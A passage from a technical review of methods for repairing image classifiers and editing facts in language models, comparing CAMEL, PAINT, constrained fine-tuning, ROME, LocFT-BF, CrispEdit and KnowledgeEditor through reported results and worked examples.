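At its best setting, ordinary augmentation reached 88.54%, only half a percentage point below the CycleGAN. The results across settings fit the theory, since a strong penalty helped with the CycleGAN's matched images and hurt with arbitrary alterations. The CycleGAN also left a smaller gap between subgroups, at most 3.13 points within a class, compared with 6.48 for ordinary augmentation. But these figures are a weak argument for training a CycleGAN if the main concern is the worst subgroup, especially as ordinary augmentation did better at both of the lower settings.

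The generated images also help little by themselves. Adding them to ordinary training raised robust accuracy by about four points, to 76.88%. Most of CAMEL's gain on Waterbirds therefore depends on the loss function in stage 2.

### Equalising is not preserving

CAMEL trains a new classifier without using the weights of the faulty one, so it is not an editor, although the word "patching" suggests a small repair to an existing program. Training starts from ImageNet weights, or from random weights for the digits. CAMEL also requires a subgroup label for every training image.

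A software patch should also leave working functions alone. The equivalent for a classifier is locality, meaning that the patch leaves behavior that already works unchanged. The table lists Goel and colleagues' results for each Waterbirds subgroup, which can be used to check this. The last column converts the change in accuracy into a change in the number of test-set errors.

| Subgroup | Test images | Ordinary training | CAMEL | Change in errors |
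|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 2,255 | 98.92% | 90.84% | +182 |
| Landbirds on water | 2,255 | 75.12% | 90.40% | −345 |
| Waterbirds on land | 642 | 72.71% | 89.69% | −109 |
| Waterbirds on water | 642 | 94.95% | 89.58% | +34 |

The four accuracies are now almost equal, partly because the weak subgroups improved and partly because the strong ones got worse. The error rate on landbirds on land rose from 1.08% to 9.16%. The paper reports that overall accuracy increased from 86.31% to 90.89% on a test set where half the images of each species have the "wrong" background. If the subgroups were as common as in the training set, overall accuracy would have fallen from 96.8% to 90.5%.

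This loss is hard to avoid because the classifier's reliance on the background produced both the good results and the bad ones. In the training set, 98% of the birds on land are landbirds, so a classifier that relies on the background gets nearly all landbirds on land right, whether or not it can recognise the birds themselves. If it stops using the background, it corrects many waterbirds on land but misclassifies the landbirds it had identified only by their background. An editor that preserved every correct answer would therefore have to preserve some of the reliance on the background.

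Equalising subgroups and preserving old behaviour are different aims and need different loss functions. CAMEL's consistency penalty compares the new classifier's predictions only with each other, not with the old classifier's, so CAMEL has no equivalent of the locality term in Editable Training.

Which aim is better depends on how the classifier will be used. By the figures above, CAMEL makes fewer errors than ordinary training on landbirds only if more than 35% of them appear on water, and on waterbirds only if more than 24% appear on land. Ordinary training would be more accurate for a birdwatching app whose users photograph most birds in their usual surroundings. Someone surveying seabirds that nest inland would prefer CAMEL. In medicine, overall accuracy is a poor guide because missing a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm.

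### Repairs that need fewer labels

Labelling the subgroup of every training image is expensive, and later methods mostly tried to avoid it. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) counts Goel and colleagues' method among those that require such labels. Its own method briefly trains an ordinary classifier, collects the training images that this classifier gets wrong, and trains a second classifier on a dataset in which those images appear many times. On Waterbirds, the collected images included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These made up 19.1% of the collection, compared with 1.2% of the training set.

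The second classifier reached a robust accuracy of 86.7% without subgroup labels on the training images. The method still needed these labels on the validation images to choose settings such as how long to train the first classifier. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, robust accuracy dropped to 62.5%. Labelling about 119 validation images was enough to avoid this drop, but someone first has to suspect that the background is causing errors.

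Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that much less retraining could be enough. They took a classifier trained normally on Waterbirds and tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Robust accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the normal images. Even a classifier trained without any birds on the "wrong" background reached 94% on grey, but only 38.4% on normal images. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to features of the background.

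Their repair, Deep Feature Reweighting, keeps all the earlier layers and trains a new last layer on a small set in which every subgroup is equally common. For Waterbirds they took this set from the validation images, so the training images needed no subgroup labels. Robust accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for GDRO. This is the closest to a patch of the methods in this section so far, since it starts from the faulty classifier and changes only one layer. But it is no better in principle at preserving old behaviour. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each subgroup was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

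The method depends on the earlier layers having learned the right features. In an artificial test by Kirichenko and colleagues, the top half of each image showed an easy digit that predicted the label perfectly during training, and the bottom half showed a car or a truck. The network learned too little about the vehicles for a new last layer to recover. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on more realistic medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group, but that the classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

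The choice of images for training the new last layer also matters. Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly better results with images that the earlier layers had not been trained on. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, based a method on this finding, using one part of the training data for the earlier layers and the other for the last layer. More recent work, such as *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation without Group Annotation* (2024), aims to do without subgroup labels altogether.

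### Patching by mixing old and new weights

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues also used the term "model patching" in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), but their aim was much closer to the everyday meaning of patching. They wanted to improve a model on tasks where it did badly without making it worse on tasks where it already did well. They took the term from software development and do not cite Goel and colleagues. Their model was CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes, so the list of classes can change without retraining.

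Their method, PAINT, has two steps. It fine-tunes CLIP on the weak task, which moves the weights from $\theta_{zs}$ to $\theta_{ft}$, and then mixes the old weights with the new:

$$\theta_{patch} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{zs} + \alpha\,\theta_{ft}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the fine-tuned model. The researchers try several values and keep the one with the best average accuracy on held-out images from the weak task and from a task that the model should still do well. They therefore choose the patch partly by how well it preserves performance on that other task, which CAMEL never did.

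Mixing the old and new weights usually gives a good compromise in large versions of CLIP, although it did not help in the two-weight network, where it amounts to taking a smaller gradient step. On nine tasks, including handwritten digits, satellite images and traffic signs, PAINT raised the accuracy of a large CLIP model by 15 to 60 percentage points and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. It worked better in larger models, whose weights changed less in direction during fine-tuning.

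One of the tests resembles the bandage problem. CLIP may classify a cat as a dog if a note on the cat has the word "dog" on it. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the model on pictures to which they had added the names of wrong classes, then tested it on 110 real photographs of objects with notes attached. Accuracy rose by 41 points, while accuracy on ImageNet again fell by less than one point. The loss was probably so small because few ImageNet photographs need written words to identify the object, whereas many correct answers on Waterbirds came from the background.

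Like drawdown, the loss on ImageNet is a net figure, so it can hide changes to individual answers. Patches also interfere with each other when applied in sequence. For a smaller CLIP model, nine rounds of fine-tuning without mixing lowered the combined accuracy on old and new tasks by 4.6 points. Mixing after each round raised it by 11 points, though the model still forgot some of what it had learned.

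Ilharco and colleagues found that stopping fine-tuning early, or penalising movement away from the original weights, gives much the same trade-off between old and new tasks. But with mixing, the model's owner can choose a different trade-off just by changing $\alpha$, without fine-tuning again.

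## Can a stored fact be replaced by fine-tuning within a limit?

PAINT protected CLIP's old abilities by moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back to their original values. Zhu and colleagues had already limited the movement of weights in December 2020, to replace facts stored in a language model. Their method, *constrained fine-tuning*, trains the model on the new facts but keeps each weight within a set distance of its original value. Researchers still use it as a simple baseline that new editors should beat.

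### Changing a fact in BERT

BERT learns to predict hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. Much of its training text comes from Wikipedia, so it also learns facts. If it completes "Natalie Lowe was born in ..." with "Sydney", its weights must contain that fact in some form.

Zhu and colleagues write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Della Pia Glacier, continent, Antarctica). To change a fact is to give it a new object. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of facts the model has stored, $\mathcal{S}$ the facts to replace and $\mathcal{M}$ their new versions, the edited model should store

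$$\mathcal{F}' = (\mathcal{F} \setminus \mathcal{S}) \cup \mathcal{M}$$

The researchers drew each new object at random from the objects of the same relation, so Della Pia Glacier's continent might change from Antarctica to Asia. They then trained the model on the question "What is the continent that Della Pia Glacier is located?" with "Asia" as the answer, and tested it with "What continent is Della Pia Glacier found on?"

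The test question is worded differently from the training sentence, so a model that had only memorised that sentence would fail. Accuracy on the changed facts therefore measures generalisation as well as reliability. The test doesn't cover the consequences of a change, such as which hemisphere the glacier is now in, and Zhu and colleagues left these to future work.

Most of their results come from T-REx, a collection of 34,039 facts covering 41 relations. Each fact has an average of about 38 Wikipedia sentences for training and one question for testing. Every answer is a single *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit. Before changing any facts, the researchers usually fine-tuned BERT on the original ones, which raised BERT-Base's accuracy from 28.85% to 50.50%.

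### From a limit on damage to a limit on weights

Ideally, the model would learn the new facts without getting worse at the others. Let $L_{new}(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on the training sentences about the changed facts, $L_{old}(\theta)$ its average loss on those about the unchanged facts, and $\theta_0$ the original weights. The ideal editor solves

$$\min_\theta\ L_{new}(\theta) \quad \text{such that} \quad L_{old}(\theta) - L_{old}(\theta_0) \le \delta$$

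The condition says that the average loss on the unchanged facts may rise by at most $\delta$. Enforcing it is expensive, because T-REx has more than 1.2 million sentences about the unchanged facts. But the loss is a continuous function of the weights, so it can't change much if the weights hardly move. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced the limit on the loss with a limit on the weights:

$$\min_\theta\ L_{new}(\theta) \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_i |\theta_i - \theta_{0,i}| \le \delta$$

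Now $\delta$ is the most that any single weight may differ from its original value. The editor no longer needs sentences about unchanged facts, so the amount of work depends only on the number of facts to be changed.

*Projected gradient descent* enforces the limit. After each gradient step, it moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies the limit, which just means cutting off whatever exceeds $\delta$. Here is one step with three weights and $\delta = 0.002$ (the weights are invented):

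| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.3100 | −0.1200 | 0.0500 |
| After the gradient step | 0.3135 | −0.1210 | 0.0440 |
| Distance moved | +0.0035 | −0.0010 | −0.0060 |
| After projection | 0.3120 | −0.1210 | 0.0480 |

The first and third weights moved more than 0.002 from their original values, so the projection brings them back to a distance of 0.002. The second keeps its new value. If the next gradient step lowered the second weight by another 0.0015, to −0.1225, the projection would return it to −0.1220, because the limit applies to the total distance from the original value, not to each step.

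Zhu and colleagues also tried limiting the Euclidean distance between the old and new weights. In the example, this would shrink all three changes by the same factor, to about +0.0010, −0.0003 and −0.0017, so a large change in one weight reduces how much the others can change. Limiting each weight separately gave more stable results.

### How tight should the limit be?

If the limit is too tight, the model can't learn the new facts, and if it is too loose, the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning. The paper reports results for several limits, using a BERT-Base model that had not yet been trained on the T-REx facts. The researchers changed 32 facts by tuning only the first of the model's 12 *blocks*, the stages through which it processes text in sequence. The last column gives the fall from 28.85% as a number of facts.

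| Limit $\delta$ | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on unchanged facts | Average of the two | Net loss of unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.63% | 27.78% | 21.7% | about 360 |
| 0.002 | 58.13% | 23.51% | 40.8% | about 1,800 |
| 0.004 | 71.25% | 17.69% | 44.5% | about 3,800 |
| none | 75.00% | 0.30% | 37.7% | about 9,700 |

Zhu and colleagues chose a limit of 0.004 here because it gave the highest average of the two accuracies. (Their summary table gives this average as 47.47%, but 71.25 and 17.69 average to 44.47.) This average gives the 32 changed facts as much weight as the 34,007 others, so one more correct answer among the changed facts raises it as much as about 1,060 more among the others. Loosening the limit from 0.002 to 0.004 raises the average, even though the model gets about four more of the changed facts right and about 2,000 more of the others wrong. Someone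 who wanted to correct a few facts in a working system would probably choose a tighter limit.

### What 32 changes cost

The table shows the results of changing 32 facts in three models. The best results for BERT came from models that had first trained on the original facts. ALBERT is a relative of BERT whose blocks all share the same weights, so any edit to those weights changes every block.

| Model and part tuned | Limit | Accuracy before | Changed facts | Unchanged facts | Net loss of unchanged facts |
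|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, last block | none | 50.50% | 82.50% | 1.12% | about 16,800 |
| BERT-Base, last block | yes | 50.50% | 77.84% | 43.40% | about 2,400 |
| BERT-Large, last block | yes | 51.39% | 72.80% | 44.70% | about 2,300 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge, all blocks | yes | 47.96% | 75.42% | 25.56% | about 7,600 |

In BERT-Base, this simple limit prevents about six sevenths of the damage, and only one or two fewer of the 32 changes succeed. But the model still gets about 2,400 fewer of the other facts right while giving the new answer on 25, a net loss of nearly 100 facts for each successful change.

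Zhu and colleagues argue that Facts as Experts, which has a separate store of facts, is not clearly easier to correct. They base this on BERT-Large scoring 77.50% on the changed facts while losing less than 4 points on the others. Those figures would average above 62%, but the paper lists 58.75% as BERT-Large's best average. With the worse BERT-Large figures in the table above, Facts as Experts would be easier to correct.

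### More changes, and reminders of the old facts

Tuning one block worked better than tuning the whole network, but the best block varied. For 32 changes it was the last one if BERT had already trained on the facts, and the first one if it had not. As the number of changes grew, the first block became the best choice in both sizes of BERT. With 512 changes to BERT-Base, the results were:

| Block tuned | Changed facts | Unchanged facts |
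|---|---|---|
| First | 72.85% | 21.06% |
| Middle | 71.09% | 16.19% |
| Last | 69.86% | 14.71% |

Even with the first block, the model loses well over half of the facts it used to get right. It now loses about 26 other facts per successful change instead of nearly 100, so the total loss grows more slowly than the number of changes, but it is still far too high for most uses. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a single block has too little capacity for so many new facts.

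To help preserve the old facts while the model learned new ones, the researchers filled half of each training batch with sentences about unchanged facts and kept the limit on the weights. With 512 changed facts, accuracy on the unchanged facts rose slightly when they tuned the last block (from 14.71% to 15.30%) but fell when they tuned the first (from 21.06% to 18.51%) or the middle one (from 16.19% to 8.73%).

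Training on the mixture went through the sentences about changed facts ten times, but covered only about a tenth of the other sentences in that time. Most unchanged facts therefore appeared far less often than the new ones. A larger share of old facts would reduce this imbalance, but the model might then fail to learn the changes.

With 32 changes, the reminders helped more than the paper's measure indicates. Accuracy on the unchanged facts was 46.47% with reminders and 43.40% without, while accuracy on the changed facts was 74.31% with reminders and 77.84% without. The paper's measure averages these two accuracies, so it is almost the same in both cases. But with reminders, the model kept about 1,000 more old facts and missed about one more of the 32 new ones. A slightly tighter limit without reminders might have had a similar effect.

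### A baseline for later editors

Constrained fine-tuning soon became a standard comparison. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, an editor that calculates a change to one middle layer to link a subject to its new object. They tested it on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that predicts the next word of a text. Their dataset, CounterFact, consists of false statements that should be hard to edit into a model, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine.

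They applied one edit at a time and counted it as successful if the model then assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one. To test locality, they asked about similar subjects for which the old answer is true, such as other physicists, and checked that the old answer remained more probable.

| Editor | Edited statement | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
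| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| De Cao and colleagues' editor | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The limit on weight changes again protects other facts, but now the correction often fails to carry over to rewordings of the edited statement. After the edit about Curie, the model described him as a medical researcher in one context and as the discoverer of radium in another. Meng and colleagues concluded that constrained fine-tuning overfits to the edited statement.

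One likely reason for the poor generalisation is that CounterFact provides only one training statement per fact, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave BERT dozens of sentences for a typical T-REx fact. The models and tests also differ, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed.

ROME was clearly better than constrained fine-tuning, but the two more elaborate editors were not. On a score combining the three columns, constrained fine-tuning got 66.9, MEND 57.9, and De Cao and colleagues' editor 52.2. Constrained fine-tuning also beat MEND on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. When 15 volunteers compared texts about 50 edited facts, they were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, though they found the text from constrained fine-tuning somewhat more fluent.

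A fixed limit is awkward when the number of edits varies, because more edits require larger changes to the weights. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which extended ROME to thousands of edits at once, replaced the hard limit in its fine-tuning baseline with *weight decay*, which penalizes large weights or weight changes but does not forbid them. With 10,000 edits to GPT-J, this baseline made nearly all the requested changes but had low locality.

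Constrained fine-tuning is still used as a baseline. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) compares its editor with constrained fine-tuning on models that, like BERT, predict hidden words from the text on both sides.

### Was fine-tuning really the problem?

By 2025, the baseline's results were much worse. Yang and colleagues tested the usual implementation on three current language models with seven or eight billion weights, and in most cases the edited models got between 0% and 0.1% of the edited facts right. The edits also badly damaged the models. LLaMA-3-8B's average score on five tests of general ability fell from 57.26 to about 15.

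They found that this implementation trains the model only on the last token of each answer. For an answer such as "New York City", the model might learn to produce "City" but not "New York". This wouldn't have mattered on T-REx, where every answer is a single token. The near-zero scores are therefore not a fair test of Zhu and colleagues' method. A fairer test would have combined the limit on the weights with training on the whole answer, but the comparison doesn't include one.

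*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) showed that the training procedure matters. It applies the loss only to the new answer, not to the prompt, and adds further training examples for each edit. With these changes, ordinary fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editors when there were many edits, and did respectably on single edits.

Yang and colleagues cycled through all the edits in small batches instead of finishing one edit before starting the next. They also searched for the best part of the network to tune, and called the method LocFT-BF. The table shows their results on LLaMA-3-8B with facts from the zsRE dataset.

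| Procedure | Facts edited | Reliability | Generalisation | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit at a time | 1,000 | 75.3% | 67.2% | 28.3 |
| Repeated passes over all edits | 1,000 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 39.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 3,000 | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 |

When facts were edited one at a time, the earliest edits were the most likely to be lost. After the researchers divided 1,000 facts into five groups and edited them in order, the model got 96% of the last group right but only 51% of the first. With repeated passes, it got 97% to 99% of each group right.

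Tuning in batches and choosing a better layer then restored almost all of the model's general ability. Yang and colleagues tuned 160 parts of LLaMA-3-8B separately. Nearly all of them could learn the new facts, which suggests that the choice of layer matters less for storing a fact than for the side effects. Tuning early layers was better for generalisation, and tuning later ones was better for general ability. The researchers prioritised general ability, which partly explains why LocFT-BF generalises less well than the version in the second row.

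LocFT-BF restricts which weights may move without limiting how far they move, so its success supports fine-tuning but not a limit on distance. The procedure also requires the model's owner to keep all earlier edits, since each new one must be mixed with them. If corrections arrive one by one, the owner must either retrain on the whole collection each time or wait for a batch to accumulate. Yang and colleagues argue that this is practical because training took less than a second per edit in most of their tests.

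*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) extends the reassessment to free-text edits and compares fine-tuning with ROME and several later editors.

### A retest with lower scores

In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) compared LocFT-BF with their own new editor. They also edited 3,000 zsRE facts in LLaMA-3-8B and let the edited model write its answers freely. They asked each question with and without a question-and-answer context. The last two columns show how well the model solved school mathematics problems and followed instructions.

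| Editor | Reliability with context | Reliability without context | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.9% | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Fine-tuning, edits in sequence | 3.6% | 0.9% | 6.5 | 19.4 |
| Fine-tuning, all edits together | 46.8% | 9.9% | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5% | 25.2% | 75.5 | 70.1 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 76.0 | 67.9 |

These results support Yang and colleagues' claims that training on all the edits together works far better than training on them in sequence, and that tuning a well-chosen layer protects the model's general abilities. But after editing with LocFT-BF, the model got at most 69.5% of the edited facts right, compared with the 99% that Yang and colleagues reported for the same model, dataset and number of edits.

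Both groups followed the same evaluation framework, WILD, so the gap probably comes from details of the training or prompts. One possible cause is the token that marks the end of an answer. Yang and colleagues added it to every training answer because a model trained without it tends to continue after the correct answer with irrelevant or wrong text.

The two papers' results differ even more for large numbers of edits. Ikram and colleagues report that LocFT-BF gets significantly worse at 10,000 edits, and attribute this to the limited capacity of a single layer, as Zhu and colleagues did with BERT. Yang and colleagues also changed a single layer, but report nearly perfect reliability at 100,000 edits. In a model with 72 billion weights, they measured 99.8% reliability and 57.6% generalisation at that scale. Until someone reproduces both results with the same code, it is unclear how many facts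 one layer can take.

Both papers show that fine-tuning can teach a model thousands of new facts while preserving its general abilities, although they disagree on how reliably the model then gives the new answers. The earlier conclusion that fine-tuning can't edit a model without ruining it still holds for the procedure it was based on, in which edits were made one after another with nothing to protect the rest of the model, but not for fine-tuning in general. Neither paper shows that the model keeps its other facts, since tests of mathematics or following instructions could easily miss a loss like that of the 2,400 facts in BERT.

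### Limiting the damage directly

CrispEdit minimises the loss on the edits while keeping the loss on a set of reference texts almost unchanged. Zhu and colleagues had considered this condition ideal but thought it required too much computation. A limit on each weight is a poor substitute, because some weights affect the loss far more than others. De Cao and colleagues had objected to weight limits for a similar reason in 2021.

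Near a minimum of the loss, the damage from a small change $\Delta\theta$ is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top H\, \Delta\theta$$

where the matrix $H$ describes the *curvature*, or how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Suppose that a model has two weights with curvatures 100 and 0.01, and that they don't interact. Moving the first by 0.002 raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 100 \cdot 0.002^2 = 0.0002$. The second can move by 0.2, a hundred times as far, for the same damage. Constrained fine-tuning would hold both to the same distance and so waste most of the room that the second weight offers.

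Zhu and colleagues derived the same approximation in an appendix. They tried a rough estimate of the curvature, which elastic weight consolidation also uses to protect important weights, but it worked no better than the equal limit. They left a more careful attempt to later work.

Ikram and colleagues made the idea practical for large models with K-FAC, an existing technique that approximates each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices. They compute these matrices once from Wikipedia text and reuse them for later edits. During fine-tuning, CrispEdit removes the high-curvature components of every gradient step, so the weights move only in directions where the loss on the reference texts is nearly flat. Ikram and colleagues also changed how they measure the damage, so the approximation no longer requires the original model to be at a minimum of its loss, which large language models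 rarely are.

CrispEdit allows more freedom than methods such as X-Edit, which keeps a layer's output the same for its anchor images. If a layer's output doesn't change, the loss can't change either. But many changes to the output also leave the loss almost the same, and CrispEdit can use those too. Ikram and colleagues prove a version of this for AlphaEdit, a language-model editor that works on the same principle as X-Edit.

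CrispEdit preserved the model's general abilities well with as few as 100 samples of reference text, while fine-tuning without the projection damaged them severely. CrispEdit made all 3,000 edits in about four minutes, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours.

CrispEdit's lead on edited facts is less consistent than the paper suggests. CrispEdit had the highest reliability on all three datasets when the test included a question-and-answer context. Without this context, AlphaEdit did better on two of them, with 50.5% against 38.4% on CounterFact and 73.9% against 28.4% on WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes to facts in Wikipedia. But AlphaEdit considerably reduced the model's general ability. On WikiBigEdit, the model's mathematics score fell from 73.5 to 58.0 with AlphaEdit, while it was 74.0 with CrispEdit.

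## What did the first language-model editors keep and reject?

Constrained fine-tuning kept every weight of BERT close to its old value, yet changing 32 facts still made the model lose about 2,400 others. In April 2021 De Cao and colleagues, at the universities of Amsterdam and Edinburgh, argued that an editor should limit changes to the model's outputs rather than to its weights. Their editor, KnowledgeEditor, is a network that learns to produce edits. In October Mitchell and colleagues, at Stanford, presented MEND, which also learns to edit but works on much larger models. Both teams explain how their methods differ from Editable Training and constrained fine-tuning.

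### The objections of 2021

De Cao and colleagues had three objections to Editable Training. It needs special, compute-intensive training before anyone can make an edit. Its results depend on many settings, such as the weights of the loss terms and the choice of layers to edit. Its loss penalises the edited model for drifting from the original but does not forbid it.

Constrained fine-tuning limits drift only in the weights. One objection is that a network's outputs depend on its weights in a highly nonlinear way, so a tiny change in the weights can alter the answers to many inputs.

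Even a single linear step shows part of the problem. Suppose a fact-checking model computes its final score by multiplying 768 features (the number in BERT-Base) by 768 weights and adding up the results. For some unrelated claim, every feature is 1 or −1 and the score is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82 that the claim is true. Two different edits each move every weight by exactly 0.004:

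| Effect of the weight changes on this claim | Largest change in any weight | Change in score | Probability afterwards | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half raise the score, half lower it | 0.004 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| All lower the score | 0.004 | −3.07 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

A limit on the weights would either allow both of these edits or reject both, although one leaves the answer unchanged and the other reverses it. The limit does cap the damage, since no edit within it can move this score by more than 3.07. A limit on the KL divergence would reject only the harmful edit.

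### A network that predicts the weight change

KnowledgeEditor is a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs another network's weights or changes to them. It receives the question, the model's current answer and the desired answer. In one example from the paper, a question-answering model gives "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and the editor has to change this to "Windhoek".

Predicting a separate change for every weight would take an enormous hypernetwork. De Cao and colleagues therefore start from the ordinary gradient for the new answer and let the hypernetwork rescale it. For each weight matrix $W$, it produces one number per row and one per column, and multiplies each entry of the gradient by the numbers for its row and column. Take a matrix with four weights, row numbers $(-0.5, 0)$ and column numbers $(0.8, 0.2)$:

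$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \odot \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & -0.1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.6 & -0.1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. Here the editor uses the gradient in the top row and ignores it in the bottom row. It also adds an offset built from rows and columns in the same way, and multiplies the whole change by a number between 0 and 1. For a 768-by-768 matrix, about 3,000 numbers determine nearly 590,000 weight changes. The editor for BERT-Base has 54 million weights, about half as many as the model it edits.

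Training adjusts the hypernetwork's weights $\phi$ and leaves the language model as it is. With $\mathcal{P}^x$ for the question and its paraphrases, $a$ for the new answer, $\theta'$ for the edited weights and $\mathcal{O}^x$ for other inputs, the task is

$$\min_\phi \sum_{\hat x \in \mathcal{P}^x} \mathcal{L}(\theta'; \hat x, a) \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{O}^x} D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid x', \theta)\,\|\,p(y \mid x', \theta')\big) \le m$$

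KnowledgeEditor measures damage with the same divergence as the locality term of Editable Training, with the two models in the same order. It puts a hard limit $m$ on this divergence, which takes the role that $\delta$ had in constrained fine-tuning.

Enforcing the limit exactly is not feasible, so the researchers used a standard approximation called Lagrangian relaxation. They multiplied the divergence's excess over $m$ by a factor and added the result to the loss. The factor rises while the divergence is above the limit and falls while it is below. They also estimated the divergence from a sample of other inputs. Whenever more than 90% of practice edits succeeded, they reduced $m$ by a fifth. For fact-checking, this lowered $m$ from 0.1 to 0.001. A divergence of 0.001 corresponds to a probability moving from 0.9 to about 0.886.

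In practice, KnowledgeEditor also trains with a penalty, but the penalty's strength adjusts automatically. After training, the hypernetwork outputs a weight change without any check that the edit stays within the limit. The objection that Editable Training doesn't guarantee small side effects therefore applies to KnowledgeEditor too. Of the methods discussed here, only constrained fine-tuning enforces its limit on every edit.

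### Results on fact-checking and question answering

For fact-checking, De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Base on FEVER, a collection of true and false claims. The model judged 77.1% of them correctly. Each edit was meant to reverse the model's judgement on one claim, so the intended new answer was usually wrong. The "kept" column gives the share of other inputs on which the model's prediction stayed the same.

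| Editor, fact-checking | Successful edits | Other predictions kept | New answer on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100% | 99.44% | 42.24% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 86.95% | 95.58% |
| Constrained fine-tuning, first layer | 100% | 99.44% | 40.30% |
| Constrained fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 94.07% | 83.30% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.80% | 98.14% | 82.69% |
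| KnowledgeEditor, trained with paraphrases | 98.50% | 98.55% | 95.25% |

Fine-tuning only the first layer protected other predictions better than KnowledgeEditor did, but left more than half of the paraphrases with the old label. Fine-tuning every layer corrected the paraphrases but changed about one in eight other predictions. KnowledgeEditor was the only editor in the table that did well at both correcting paraphrases and protecting other predictions, and only when it was trained with paraphrases. Without them, it generalised about as well as constrained fine-tuning of all layers but changed only a third as many other predictions.

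The researchers produced these paraphrases by translating each claim into German and back, then discarded every version on which the unedited model's prediction differed from its prediction on the original claim. This made the paraphrases relatively easy, because an edit only had to carry over to wordings that the model already treated alike.

The question-answering model was BART-Base, which writes its answers word by word, and the questions came from the zsRE dataset. Each edit aimed to replace the model's answer with one of its own less probable answers to the same question.

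| Editor, question answering | Successful edits | Other predictions kept | New answer on human paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 98.68% | 91.43% | 93.59% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 67.55% | 98.84% |
| Constrained fine-tuning, first layer | 81.44% | 92.86% | 78.21% |
| Constrained fine-tuning, all layers | 80.65% | 95.56% | 79.38% |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with paraphrases | 94.12% | 98.56% | 94.53% |
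| The same, repeated until the edit succeeds | 99.55% | 97.68% | 97.10% |

KnowledgeEditor's advantage in locality is larger here. The paper attributes the greater damage from fine-tuning to how such a model generates answers, since a slight shift in probabilities can change which answer ranks first, whereas a yes-or-no classifier changes its label only when the probability crosses one half.

Applying KnowledgeEditor repeatedly, as the fine-tuning baselines do with their gradient steps, nearly eliminated the remaining failures, although the researchers had trained it only for single updates. Because the right weighting of the measures is unknown, they also compared the methods under 1,000 random weightings. They estimate that the repeated version has about a 97% chance of beating all the baselines on fact-checking and an 88% chance on question answering.

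### Did weight limits really fail?

De Cao and colleagues isolated the effect of the limit by training a second version of their hypernetwork that limited the Euclidean size of the weight change instead of the KL divergence. More than 99% of its edits succeeded, but the edited models kept only 45.10% of their other predictions on fact-checking and 46.66% on question answering. The researchers took this as evidence that limits on weights don't work.

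This is good evidence that a *learned* editor needs to see other inputs during training. If training only limits how much the weights change, nothing discourages the editor from finding a small change that gives the requested label to almost any claim. If the model had called about half the claims true, such a change would leave roughly half of its predictions unchanged and would carry over to nearly every paraphrase. The fact-checking results fit this pattern, since 99.01% of the paraphrases received the new label.

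The same tables contradict the broader conclusion. When every layer could change, the weight limit raised the share of predictions kept from 86.95% to 94.07% on fact-checking, and from 67.55% to 95.56% on question answering. But with the limit, almost a fifth of the question-answering edits failed. The largest limit the researchers tested was 0.001, a quarter of the 0.004 that Zhu and colleagues had chosen for BERT-Base before it trained on the facts. Zhu and colleagues had also found that their model learned few of the new facts at 0.001, so a looser limit might have given a better balance here too.

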